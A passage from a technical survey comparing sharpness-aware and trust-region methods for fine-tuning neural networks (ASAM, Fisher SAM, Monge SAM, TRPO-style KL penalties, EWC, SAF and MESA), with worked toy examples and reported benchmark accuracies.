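ε = ρ w²∇L / ‖w∇L‖

Here w² and the products are taken entry by entry. The rest of the algorithm is the same as SAM's.

In the earlier example, with w = (0.1, 1) and gradient (1, 1), ASAM with ρ = 0.5 moves the weights by about (0.005, 0.498), almost entirely along w₂, the larger weight. The gradient there is about (1.05, 1.50), so ASAM turns the step towards w₂, whereas SAM turned it towards w₁, where the curvature is high. Rescaling these two weights would change the loss, so ASAM has no symmetry to correct here, and the example shows only how strongly it responds to the size of a weight.

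On (xy − 1)², which does have the symmetry, ASAM stretches or shrinks both weights by the same fraction, so the gradient at the nudged point has the same direction as the ordinary gradient. With small steps, ASAM therefore reaches the valley at the same point as gradient descent and, unlike SAM, does not drift along it. In simulations on this loss, *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) also found that ASAM stopped at points all along the valley and generally missed the flattest one.

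In the toy model of fine-tuning, SAM's drift corrected the output on the unfamiliar input when the pre-trained feature had the right scale, but increased the error when the feature was twice as large. ASAM would match ordinary fine-tuning in both cases, so it would lose the correction in the first and avoid the added error in the second.

Kwon and colleagues add 0.01 to each |w| so that weights near zero can still move. This makes the invariance only approximate for weights of about that size or smaller. They do not scale biases (constants that a unit adds to its input), because the relevant symmetry for biases is a shift rather than a rescaling.

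Kwon and colleagues tried a range of values and chose ρ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100. These are ten times SAM's radii on the same datasets, but the typical change to each weight is still small because the limit applies to the relative changes of all the weights combined. In a network with 36 million weights, ρ = 0.5 allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.008% per weight. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) points out that someone still has to tune this radius by hand. For a translation model, Kwon and colleagues used 0.2.

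They also tested whether the new measure tracks the gap between training and test performance. Across networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, the rank correlation with the gap was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness, where 1 would mean that both quantities put the networks in the same order. The correlation improved most when only weight decay varied, rising from −0.30 to 0.53. That fits the rescaling objection, since weight decay shrinks weights and can change sharpness without a matching change in the function. When only dropout varied, adaptive sharpness did slightly worse (−0.09 against 0.10). These results cover only ID data, not the correlation with OOD error.

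The gains in accuracy were much smaller than the gain in correlation. WideResNet-28-10 scored 81.6% on CIFAR-100 with SGD, 83.4% with SAM and 83.7% with ASAM. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 75.8% with SGD, 76.4% with SAM and 76.6% with ASAM.

In *SAMSON*, Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, continued training it on ImageNet, and found no advantage for ASAM over SAM. With ρ tuned for each method, SAM scored 70.36% and ASAM 70.35%, up from 69.76% before the extra training. They object that ASAM ignores the range of weights within each layer, which can vary widely across a network. Their method divides each weight by a measure of its layer's overall size, but it reached only 70.37% at best.

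### Fisher SAM: nudges measured by their effect on predictions

In *Fisher SAM*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2022) consider ASAM's scaling ad hoc. They argue that, because the usual losses depend on the weights only through the predicted probabilities, a neighbourhood should contain the models whose predictions are close to the current model's, even if their weights are far away.

The Fisher SAM paper also objects that ASAM barely perturbs weights near zero. Its example fits the mean and width of a bell curve, using a loss with one flat and one sharp minimum. When the mean starts near zero, ASAM barely perturbs it and misses the flat minimum, which Fisher SAM finds. However, the mean behaves like a bias, since zero has no special meaning for it, and ASAM in its recommended form does not scale the perturbation of biases by their size. The objection is stronger for a new output layer in fine-tuning,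 because if its weights start close to zero, ASAM at first perturbs them very little compared with the pre-trained weights.

Fisher SAM limits the average KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the nudge ε. For small nudges, this divergence is proportional to εᵀFε, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Each diagonal entry of F is the squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to one weight, averaged over inputs and over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose a model applies a sigmoid to the score w × x and gets a probability of 0.8. The entry for w is then 0.8 × 0.2 × x², which is 0.16 for x = 1 and 1,600 for x = 100. When x = 100, a nudge to w that is a hundred times smaller changes the prediction by the same amount.

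The neighbourhood is the ellipsoid εᵀFε ≤ ρ², and the nudge that raises the loss most, to first order, is

ε = ρF⁻¹∇L / √(∇LᵀF⁻¹∇L)

Replacing F in the same formula with the identity matrix gives SAM, and replacing it with a diagonal matrix of entries 1/w² gives ASAM.

ASAM's choice to scale by weight size is less arbitrary than Kim and colleagues suggest, because for two multiplied weights it matches the diagonal of the Fisher matrix F at every minimum. If we treat the output xy as the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the diagonal entries of F are y² and x². At any minimum xy = 1, so these equal 1/x² and 1/y², which are ASAM's entries.

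### When the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian

If F equals the Hessian, which in the running example has curvatures 10 and 1 on its diagonal, Fisher SAM with ρ = 0.05 perturbs the weights by about (0.005, 0.048). The gradient there is about (1.048, 1.048), which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1.048. Fisher SAM therefore loses SAM's extra movement in the high-curvature direction, and a slightly higher learning rate would have produced the same step.

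The same cancellation happens for any quadratic loss whose Hessian H equals F. A nudge ε changes the gradient by Hε, and Fisher SAM's nudge is proportional to H⁻¹∇L, so the change is a multiple of ∇L.

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives a matching result for the loss. To first order, the nudge raises the loss by ρ√(2(L − L*)), where L* is the lowest possible loss. This rise depends on the current loss but not on which directions are flat, whereas SAM's nudge raises the loss least along flat directions. At a minimum of the loss, the largest rise is always ½ρ². With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.005 for both w² and 100w², although the second is a hundred times sharper when measured over SAM's ball.

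For the log loss, the two matrices are equal when the model's scores are linear in its weights, as in linear probing. They are also equal on average over the labels when the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies. Neither condition necessarily holds early in the fine-tuning of a whole network.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the Fisher approach may be the most natural and robust setting for flatness-aware methods. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) distinguishes SAM, which penalises the largest curvature near a minimum, from penalties on changes in predictions, which weight each direction by the Fisher matrix. When the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are closely aligned, both penalties depend on the same curvature, but they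 remain different objectives. This alignment does not justify replacing SAM with Fisher SAM, because dividing by the curvature removes what SAM penalises.

In *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization*, Dufort-Labbé, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) address this problem by dividing by a slowly updated average of the curvature, so that the nudge still responds to places where the local curvature differs from the average. Suppose the average curvatures are 10 and 1, but the weights are in a "pothole" where the curvature along w₂ is 5. At w = (0.1, 1), the nudge then increases the gradient by about 1% along w₁ and 5% along w₂, so the correction favours the unusually sharp direction. Their analysis uses a simplified quadratic landscape, and they note that it may not carry over to deep networks.

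### What the Fisher SAM code computes

The full Fisher matrix of a network with 36 million weights would have more than 10¹⁵ entries. Kim and colleagues first keep only the diagonal, which they estimate by averaging the squared gradients of the individual training examples. Standard software normally returns only the gradient for the whole batch, so they then replace the average of the squares with the square of the average:

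F ≈ diag( (∇L)² )

This makes a Fisher SAM update almost as fast as a SAM update (0.233 seconds per batch against 0.232). But using the exact inverse of each diagonal entry, 1/f, would give a nudge proportional to ∇L/(∇L)² = 1/∇L, which is largest for the weights with the smallest gradients. The experiments instead use 1/(1 + cf), where c is usually 1.

These changes produce a different method from the one in the derivation. In the running example, both entries of the gradient are 1, so the approximation gives both directions the same Fisher value and does not reflect their curvatures of 10 and 1. The nudge is (0.025, 0.025), in the same direction as SAM's but shorter, and the resulting gradient is again larger in the steep direction. The cancellation described above therefore applies more to the ideal method than to the code. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware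 Minimization* (2026) warns more generally against treating Fisher estimates based on training gradients as exact estimates of the Hessian. The squared batch gradient is an extreme case because it is zero at a minimum, whatever the curvature of the loss there.

In a large network with c = 1, Fisher SAM's implemented nudge should be very close to SAM's, so the two methods should behave similarly at the same radius. Even if the gradient had length 10, its average squared entry across 36 million weights would be about 0.000003, so the factor 1/(1 + f) would be almost exactly 1. At most 100 weights could have a gradient entry of magnitude 1 or more.

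### Monge SAM changes only the length

Jacobsen and Arvanitidis object that Fisher SAM works only for models that define probabilities, that its diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix ignores correlations between weights, and that its replacement for the matrix's inverse is ad hoc. The first objection matters little for classifiers and language models, which output probabilities, but the other two apply to every network that is too large for the exact matrix.

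Monge SAM measures distance along the loss surface itself. It replaces F with I + ∇L∇Lᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix has an exact inverse that takes little computation, and the nudge simplifies to SAM's nudge divided by √(1 + ‖∇L‖²). The nudge therefore always points in the same direction as SAM's, but gets shorter as the gradient gets steeper.

The table compares the methods on the running example, where the ordinary gradient is (1, 1).

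| Method | ρ | Nudge | Gradient used for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.05 | (0.035, 0.035) | (1.354, 1.035) |
| ASAM | 0.5 | (0.005, 0.498) | (1.050, 1.498) |
| Fisher SAM, F equal to the Hessian | 0.05 | (0.005, 0.048) | (1.048, 1.048) |
| Fisher SAM, as implemented | 0.05 | (0.025, 0.025) | (1.250, 1.025) |
| Monge SAM | 0.05 | (0.020, 0.020) | (1.204, 1.020) |

Jacobsen and Arvanitidis describe Monge SAM as invariant to reparametrisation, but Dinh and colleagues' objection still applies. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so Monge SAM's neighbourhood is the same ball as SAM's. The sharpness values at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are therefore the same as under SAM, and still unequal.

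Monge SAM's practical advantage is that it is more stable than SAM across learning rates. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, at three learning rates with ρ = 0.01. Monge SAM reached a loss of 0.584 at all three. SAM reached 0.607 at the lowest rate, but at the other two its loss was 4.852, the same as guessing uniformly among the 128 pairs in a batch.

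They then used a different dataset to measure how similarly CLIP arranged images and their captions, by counting shared nearest neighbours. With the best settings for each method, the score was 0.446 for Monge SAM, 0.405 for SAM and 0.388 for Adam, compared with 0.351 before fine-tuning. The change of dataset makes this test more relevant to distribution shift than most tests of these methods, but the score measures alignment rather than accuracy, and the comparison did not include ASAM or Fisher SAM.

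Monge SAM's shorter perturbations can also be a disadvantage. When Jacobsen and Arvanitidis started from an image network deliberately trained into a poor minimum, SAM with ρ = 0.05 escaped and improved substantially, while Monge SAM stayed in that minimum. They suggest that staying near the starting point could help a good pre-trained model avoid forgetting, but they did not test that in this experiment.

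### Does the shape improve accuracy?

Kim and colleagues trained eight kinds of network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Fisher SAM matched or beat SAM on all of them. On CIFAR-100, seven of the networks used the same radius for both methods. Fisher SAM led by 0.3 to 0.6 points on six of these and tied on the seventh. The two nudges are nearly equal, which does not explain such a consistent lead.

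Dufort-Labbé and colleagues did not reproduce this result. They compared SAM and Fisher SAM on four networks and the same two datasets, with five runs each. SAM had the higher average in six of the eight comparisons, Fisher SAM had it in one, and the two tied in one. No difference exceeded 0.3 points.

They also object that Fisher SAM uses its geometry only to choose the nudge and then applies an ordinary update. Kim and colleagues had left an update that uses the same geometry for future work. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested both uses with their own learned curvature matrix, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Changing the neighbourhood alone made almost no difference. Accuracy was 81.1% with SAM, 80.9% with Fisher SAM, and 81.2% when the learned matrix shaped only the nudge. It was 81.8% when the matrix also shaped the update.

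Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16, an image model pre-trained on ImageNet, for 200 epochs on each of three smaller datasets. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | SGD | SAM (ρ = 0.05) | ASAM (ρ = 0.1) | Fisher SAM (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.97% | 87.99% | 87.97% | 88.39% |
| Cars | 92.85% | 93.29% | 93.28% | 93.42% |
| Flowers | 94.53% | 95.05% | 95.08% | 95.26% |

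SAM and ASAM score almost the same throughout, and Fisher SAM leads them by 0.1 to 0.4 points. But the methods also used different radii, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the neighbourhood's shape. Fisher SAM's radius was twice SAM's, which alone could explain its lead, and ASAM's was a tenth of the radius that Kwon and colleagues chose for CIFAR-100. The tests are also all in-distribution, so they measure transfer to a new task, not robustness to distribution shift.

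## Penalties for moving away from an earlier model: TRPO-style regularisers and MESA

Fisher SAM uses the KL divergence to limit a perturbation of the weights, which it undoes before updating them. Trust-region methods use the same divergence to keep the updated model's predictions close to those of an earlier version. The approach comes from reinforcement learning, where it addresses a problem other than forgetting.

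### Trust region policy optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a system such as a simulated robot observes its state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The policy also determines which states the robot reaches, so data collected with one policy are a poor guide to a very different one. A walking robot passes through much the same positions after a small change to its gait, but a drastic change may make it fall and end up in positions that the data do not cover.

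Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a limit on the resulting error. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, where a factor γ shrinks each reward for every step of delay. Let Ĵ be an estimate of J that assumes the new policy visits the same states as the old one. Then

J(new) ≥ Ĵ(new) − C × max KL(old ‖ new), with C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)²

The maximum is over all states, and A is the most that any single action can gain or lose compared with the old policy's average. When the two policies are identical, the right-hand side equals the old policy's true reward, so any update that raises the right-hand side above that value must also raise the true reward.

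This guarantee is too cautious to use directly. With γ = 0.99, the value in the robot experiments, and A = 1, C is 39,600. A divergence of 0.01 nats in a single state would then subtract 396 from the guaranteed reward, so the permitted updates would be tiny. Smaller coefficients allow larger updates, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), replaces the penalty with a hard limit:

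maximise Ĵ(new) subject to average KL(old ‖ new) ≤ δ

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies across states, rather than the maximum, because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every state. The limit, δ, is 0.01 in all the paper's experiments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived a bound, which depends on δ, on how much reward an update within this average limit can lose.

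The evidence that a hard limit beats a fixed penalty is mixed. When Schulman and colleagues used a fixed penalty coefficient, their simulated robots learned the two easier tasks but not how to hop or walk forwards, whereas TRPO learned all of them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared penalties on seven simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. They found that having some penalty mattered far more than adapting it. Training without a penalty averaged −0.39, while fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 10 scored between 0.62 and 0.72. An adaptive coefficient, which doubles when the divergence is well above a target and halves when it is well below, scored between 0.68 and 0.74.

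Clipping scored best in that comparison, at 0.82. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20% in one update. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show in *KLip-PPO* that its gradient is exactly that of a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample, so clipping can be seen as a form of penalty rather than a third approach.

### From a hard limit to an added penalty

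In supervised fine-tuning, the model's behaviour does not change the data, so the training loss remains an exact measure of performance on the fine-tuning set however far the model moves. TRPO's original justification therefore does not apply. Researchers adopted trust regions for fine-tuning to prevent overfitting and forgetting.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tuned language models with a penalty on the divergence between the model's predictions and those of an earlier version. They used the symmetric KL divergence, which adds the divergences in both directions. Sherborne and colleagues use one direction only, in a baseline that they call TRPO:

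training loss + λ × average KL(previous step ‖ current step)

The average is over training inputs, and λ is set to 0.1. Computing the earlier model's predictions takes one extra forward pass and no extra backward pass. Unlike δ, which caps the divergence, λ sets the weight of the divergence penalty, so the model can move further from the earlier model if this lowers the training loss by more than it raises the penalty.

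For a classifier, we can compare the strength of the penalty with that of the loss by taking the gradient of each with respect to the correct label's score. The loss gradient is the predicted probability of that label minus 1. The gradient of the KL penalty, before scaling by λ, is the predicted probability minus the reference model's. Suppose λ is 0.1, the current probability is 0.80, and the reference is the previous step's model, which gave 0.79. The loss then contributes −0.20 and the penalty contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is 200 times smaller in magnitude. If the reference model's probability were 0.60, the penalty would contribute 0.02, a tenth as much as the loss. The choice of reference model can therefore matter more than the choice of λ.

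### The divergence of a small step

We can describe all these penalties with one formula if the change in weights, Δ, is small. The divergence of the model at θ from the model at θ + Δ is the average of ln p(y; θ) − ln p(y; θ + Δ), where y is a label drawn from the predictions at θ. Expanding the second logarithm in powers of Δ gives

KL ≈ −Δ·E[∇ln p] − ½ΔᵀE[∇²ln p]Δ

where E is the average over labels. The first average is zero. Each label contributes p × ∇ln p = ∇p, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The same argument removes one part of the second average and leaves E[∇²ln p] = −E[∇ln p ∇ln pᵀ], which is minus the Fisher information matrix F. Averaging over inputs as well gives

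KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

In the earlier sigmoid example, with a probability of 0.8 and x = 1, the Fisher value was 0.16. Increasing the weight by 0.1 should therefore produce a divergence of ½ × 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0008 nats, which is close to the exact value of 0.00078. Doubling the change to 0.2 roughly quadruples the divergence, to 0.0031.

This approximation is the same for either direction of the divergence and twice as large for the symmetric version. The guarantee behind TRPO also holds with either direction, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes when applying that guarantee to language models.

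TRPO uses the expansion to choose its step. If g is the gradient of the reward estimate, the best small step within the limit is

Δ = √(2δ) F⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g)

TRPO's step has the same form as Fisher SAM's perturbation, with ρ = √(2δ), but TRPO moves towards higher reward and keeps the new weights. Schulman and colleagues compute only products of the Fisher matrix F with vectors, about ten per update, so they never have to store F. They then shorten the step until it improves the reward estimate and satisfies the exact KL limit. Without this check, occasional large steps ruined the policy.

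The penalty used in fine-tuning needs none of this, because standard software can differentiate the KL divergence directly. For small changes, its effect is

gradient ≈ ∇L(θ) + λF(θ − r)

where r stands for the reference model's weights. The penalty pulls the weights towards r, most strongly in directions that affect predictions on the training inputs.

### Three choices of reference model

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts a number using a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. Here F = 1 and the formula is exact. After pre-training, θ is 0, and the fine-tuning loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The table shows θ during training with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1. The moving average keeps 90% of its old value at each step.

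| Reference model | θ after 10 steps | θ after 50 steps | Final θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Previous step | 0.615 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Moving average of past weights | 0.509 | 0.907 | 1 |
| Pre-trained model | 0.446 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

When the reference is the model from the previous step, the penalty opposes the most recent update. This slows training slightly, but the penalty vanishes once the weights stop moving, so it does not change where they stop.

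A moving average of the weights lags further behind the current weights than the previous step's weights do. If the weights move at a steady pace and the average keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step, the average trails by β/(1 − β) steps. The lag is 9 steps for β = 0.9 and 999 steps for β = 0.999, the value that Sherborne and colleagues used. With β = 0.999 and the same λ, the pull towards the average is 999 times as strong as the pull towards the previous step's weights. But the average eventually catches up, and the penalty again vanishes.

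Of the earlier models that a penalty can use as a reference, only the pre-trained model stays fixed during training. A penalty for moving away from it changes the solution itself, which becomes a compromise between fitting the new data and keeping the old predictions.

The timing of the comparison also matters. In the first version of their method, Jiang and colleagues penalise the difference between the next model and the current one, and they find each new model by taking several small optimiser steps. With only one step, the penalty would have no effect, because the step starts at the reference model, where the gradient of the divergence is zero. Their experiments use a single step, but with a moving average as the reference, so the penalty has an effect after the first update. Sherborne and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the current model with the one before it.

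### Anchoring weights or predictions

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, also pulls a model back towards its starting point. It adds a penalty on each weight θᵢ:

L(θ) + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix. The paper compares the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that mattered more to the old task. It justifies the formula by treating the posterior over the weights, given the old task's data, as a normal distribution with mean θ* and the Fisher entries as its diagonal precision.

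EWC's formula looks like the KL penalty with the pre-trained model as reference, but EWC computes F on data from the old task, so it protects weights that affect the old predictions. The KL penalty uses the fine-tuning inputs and protects predictions only on those. EWC therefore needs some of the old data, though perhaps not much. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images were enough for a stable estimate of F on CIFAR-10. EWC is still used as a point of comparison for large pre-trained models, for example in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026).

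The toy model of fine-tuning, in which ordinary training gives 0.79 instead of 1 on the unfamiliar input, shows why the choice of data matters. A penalty on the training prediction can only move the head v and the feature weight b₁ along the same path as the loss. If the reference is the previous step or a moving average, training with very small steps therefore ends at the same point and still outputs 0.79 on the unfamiliar input.

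The result is worse when the pre-trained model is the reference. The new head starts at v = 0, so the reference prediction is 0. A penalty as strong as the loss then leaves the model with an output of 0.5 on its training example and about 0.46 on the unfamiliar input. EWC applied to the feature but not to the new head brings b₁ back to 1 and v to 1, which gives the right answer.

This comparison favours EWC because the pre-trained feature is correct and the penalty does not conflict with the loss. But it also shows a general problem with new heads. Before fine-tuning, XLM-R with a randomly initialised head cannot usefully predict whether one sentence contradicts another, so staying close to its predictions preserves nothing of value. GPT-2 keeps its original output layer, so its pre-trained predictions are a sensible reference. The KL penalties that developers use when training large language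 models also have a sensible reference.

A penalty towards the pre-trained model's predictions is also a form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. For the log loss, adding λ × KL(reference ‖ current) has the same gradient as training on a blend of the true label and the reference model's probabilities, apart from an overall factor of 1 + λ. For example, if the reference gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first label is correct and λ = 0.1, the blended target is about 0.973, 0.018 and 0.009. This equivalence is exact, however far apart the two models are. The limitation is that the new model is trained to match the old one only on the fine-tuning inputs.

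### How small steps add up

Even when the divergence of each step is limited, the divergence from the starting model can be much larger than the sum over the steps, because divergence grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Suppose each step has a divergence of 10⁻⁶ nats and all the steps point the same way. After 1,000 steps, the weights have moved 1,000 times as far as in one step, so the divergence from the starting model is 1,000² × 10⁻⁶ = 1 nat, while the divergences of the individual steps sum to only 0.001 nats.

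In the normal-distribution model, each of these steps moves the mean by 0.0014, and the mean ends up 1.4 from where it started. For a model with two labels, a divergence of 1 nat could mean that one label's probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.16.

If the steps pointed in random directions, the squared distances would add up instead, and the total would be about 0.001 nats after all. Fine-tuning lies between these cases because noise from small batches partly cancels while the systematic part of the gradient accumulates. Sherborne and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for 50,000 steps. If all those steps pointed in the same direction, each would have to stay below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats to guarantee a total divergence of at most 1 nat.

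Drift is desirable in reinforcement learning, because a robot that starts out unable to walk has to end up with a very different policy. TRPO only has to keep each update safe. In fine-tuning, the penalty is also expected to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. Jiang and colleagues reason that because their method keeps each model close to the one before, it can "effectively retain the knowledge" from pre-training. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, likewise justify trust regions by the need for guarantees against forgetting, and describe them as bounding the divergence between consecutive updates. But a bound on single steps does not support either conclusion. In Sherborne and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the previous-step penalty left perplexity on art at 46.0, worse than the 44.2 with Adam alone.

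Using a moving average as the reference only delays drift from the pre-trained model. With β = 0.999, the pre-trained weights still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 steps, but less than 1% after 5,000, so for most of a 50,000-step run the reference is a recent fine-tuned model. A moving average may still help if most of the damage happens early, while a new head is adjusting. However, the reference model's head is also untrained then.

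### SAF: penalising changes in stored predictions

*Sharpness-Aware Training for Free* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar penalty for a different reason, to get SAM's benefits without its second forward and backward pass. The paper proposed two methods, Sharpness-Aware Training for Free (SAF) and Memory-Efficient Sharpness-Aware Training (MESA).

The derivation starts from the first-order estimate of sharpness. SAM's nudge raises the loss by about R = ρ‖∇L‖. An ordinary gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss on the same batch by about η‖∇L‖², which equals (η/ρ²)R². A large drop therefore indicates high sharpness by this measure. In the two-weight example from the section on SAM, with ρ and η both 0.05, R is 0.071. The predicted drop is 0.1, and the actual drop is 0.086.

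Successive updates use different batches, so ordinary training does not reveal how much the loss on one batch has dropped. Du and colleagues instead consider the loss on the current batch at each earlier point in training. They argue that the average drop per step estimates the sharpness along the path. In that average, the intermediate losses cancel, leaving

[loss at an earlier point − current loss] / number of steps

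If this difference were added to the training objective, the model could reduce it by raising its current loss. Du and colleagues note that the term would cancel the ordinary loss, so they instead use the KL divergence between the model's earlier and current predictions, which they call the trajectory loss.

That replacement is a heuristic, and it changes what training penalises. The difference in losses is positive when the model improves and negative when it gets worse, whereas the KL divergence is positive whenever the predictions change. The first-order estimate is also a weak measure of flatness. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient and R are both zero, whether the loss is w² or 100w². The derivation does support discouraging sudden drops in the loss, assuming that they lead into narrow valleys.

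SAF stores the model's output for every training example and compares it with the output three epochs later. The penalty starts after a few epochs, once the predictions are reasonably stable. Training computes these outputs anyway, so SAF adds almost no computation. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it processed 1,612 images per second, compared with 1,627 for SGD and 802 for SAM.

SAF divides the scores for both sets of predictions by a temperature of 5 before converting them into probabilities. This turns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The penalty then depends more on how the model ranks the unlikely labels, which would barely affect an ordinary KL divergence.

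### MESA: replacing the stored predictions with an averaged model

SAF needs memory to store the model's outputs from earlier epochs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, so storing three epochs of outputs at four bytes per number takes about 15 billion bytes. Du and colleagues report 14,643 MB for ImageNet and 57 MB for CIFAR. Larger datasets can make this impractical.

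SAF also needs to see each example more than once, because it compares the model's current prediction with an earlier one. In Sherborne and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, training ran for 50,000 steps of 16,384 tokens, or about 820 million tokens from a training set of 1.1 billion. If the batches did not repeat any text, SAF would have had no earlier predictions to use.

MESA solves both problems by computing the reference predictions when it needs them. It keeps an exponential moving average of the weights, v, and at each step:

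1. updates the average to βv + (1 − β)θ;
2. runs the batch through both the current model and the averaged model;
3. adds λ × KL(averaged ‖ current) to the training loss, with the same temperature of 5;
4. updates the current weights with the gradient of the total, treating the averaged model as fixed.

MESA stores only one extra copy of the weights, which takes 98 MB for ResNet-50. Its extra forward pass reduces training speed by about 15%, whereas SAM halves it. MESA returns the current weights as the finished model, rather than their average as EMASAM does.

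Du and colleagues connect the moving average to their derivation by writing it as the current weights with past updates partly undone. MESA undoes almost all of the latest update and progressively less of older ones. The path from the averaged model to the current one therefore consists mainly of recent updates, and the penalty emphasises sharpness along those updates. Du and colleagues consider this an advantage over SAF, whose estimate gives recent steps less weight as the learning rate falls.

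### Accuracy compared with SAM

The table shows test accuracy for networks that Du and colleagues trained from scratch. The CIFAR figures are averages over three runs.

| Network and dataset | SGD | SAM | SAF | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.0% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.8% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 80.2% | 80.1% | 79.8% |
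| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 80.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.7% | 83.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| PyramidNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 81.9% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% |

Both methods clearly beat SGD and roughly match SAM on CIFAR-100, where MESA trails SAM by up to 0.5 points on the ResNets and leads by about 0.1 points on the other two networks. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where MESA and SAM differ by less than 0.3 points. Matching SAM is useful because MESA needs much less compute.

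The larger leads on ImageNet warrant more caution. For ResNet-50, the appendix lists a weight decay of 0.0001 for SAF and MESA but 0.00003 for SGD and SAM, so the new penalty is not the only difference. The ResNet-101 settings match, and there MESA leads SAM by half a point.

None of these experiments involves fine-tuning or distribution shift. Du and colleagues leave language tasks to future work and do not report the averaged model's accuracy. In the EMASAM experiments, averaging the weights alone improved accuracy. If MESA's averaged model is also better than the current one, the gains may come from distilling a better teacher rather than from flatness or a trust region. Jiang and colleagues point out that their moving-average penalty matches the existing Mean Teacher method, in which an averaged model supplies the targets.

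### Sharpness method or trust region?

Du and colleagues present MESA as a sharpness-aware method, while Sherborne and colleagues class it as a variant of TRPO. The trust-region description follows from the formula, because MESA penalises divergence from a reference model. Apart from the temperature and the direction of the divergence, the penalty is almost the same as the one Jiang and colleagues derived from trust regions three years earlier.

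There is also some basis for describing MESA's penalty as a sharpness penalty. For small changes and without the temperature, it is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the displacement from the averaged weights to the current ones and F is the Fisher information matrix. If the model's probabilities match the true label frequencies, F equals the Hessian of the loss, so near a minimum ½ΔᵀFΔ is approximately how much moving the weights by Δ raises the loss. MESA therefore penalises something like sharpness, but in the direction that training has recently moved rather than in the worst direction. If the weights bounce from side to side across a narrow valley, their average lies near the middle, and the penalty pulls them towards it.

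MESA damps movement in steep directions, but this does not mean that it moves the model to where those directions are less steep. On the loss (xy − 1)², SAM drifts towards the flattest minimum at (1, 1). A penalty on the prediction xy has a gradient parallel to that of the loss, so with small steps MESA reaches the valley at the same point as gradient descent and stays there.

In real networks, though, Du and colleagues found that sharpness, by SAM's own measure with ρ = 0.05, fell markedly under both SAF and MESA as soon as the penalty began. The loss surfaces they plotted for SAF and MESA look as flat as SAM's, but the plots show only two random directions and can easily miss the steepest ones. The penalties may well reduce sharpness, but SAM reached lower sharpness than either method in the second half of training and was still less accurate on ImageNet.

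## Penalising sensitivity to input noise: R3F

The penalties in the previous section compare a model with an earlier version of itself. R3F (Robust Representations through Regularized Finetuning), by Aghajanyan and colleagues, instead compares the current model's predictions on an input with its predictions on the same input plus a little random noise. They present it as a way to approximate a trust region with little computation.

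### From a limit on features to noise on inputs

A language model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers then use the embeddings to compute features, also called the representation. Aghajanyan and colleagues start from an ideal update, which lowers the loss as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence between the feature distributions before and after the update at a fixed value. Nobody can compute this update directly because it requires the probability density of the features.

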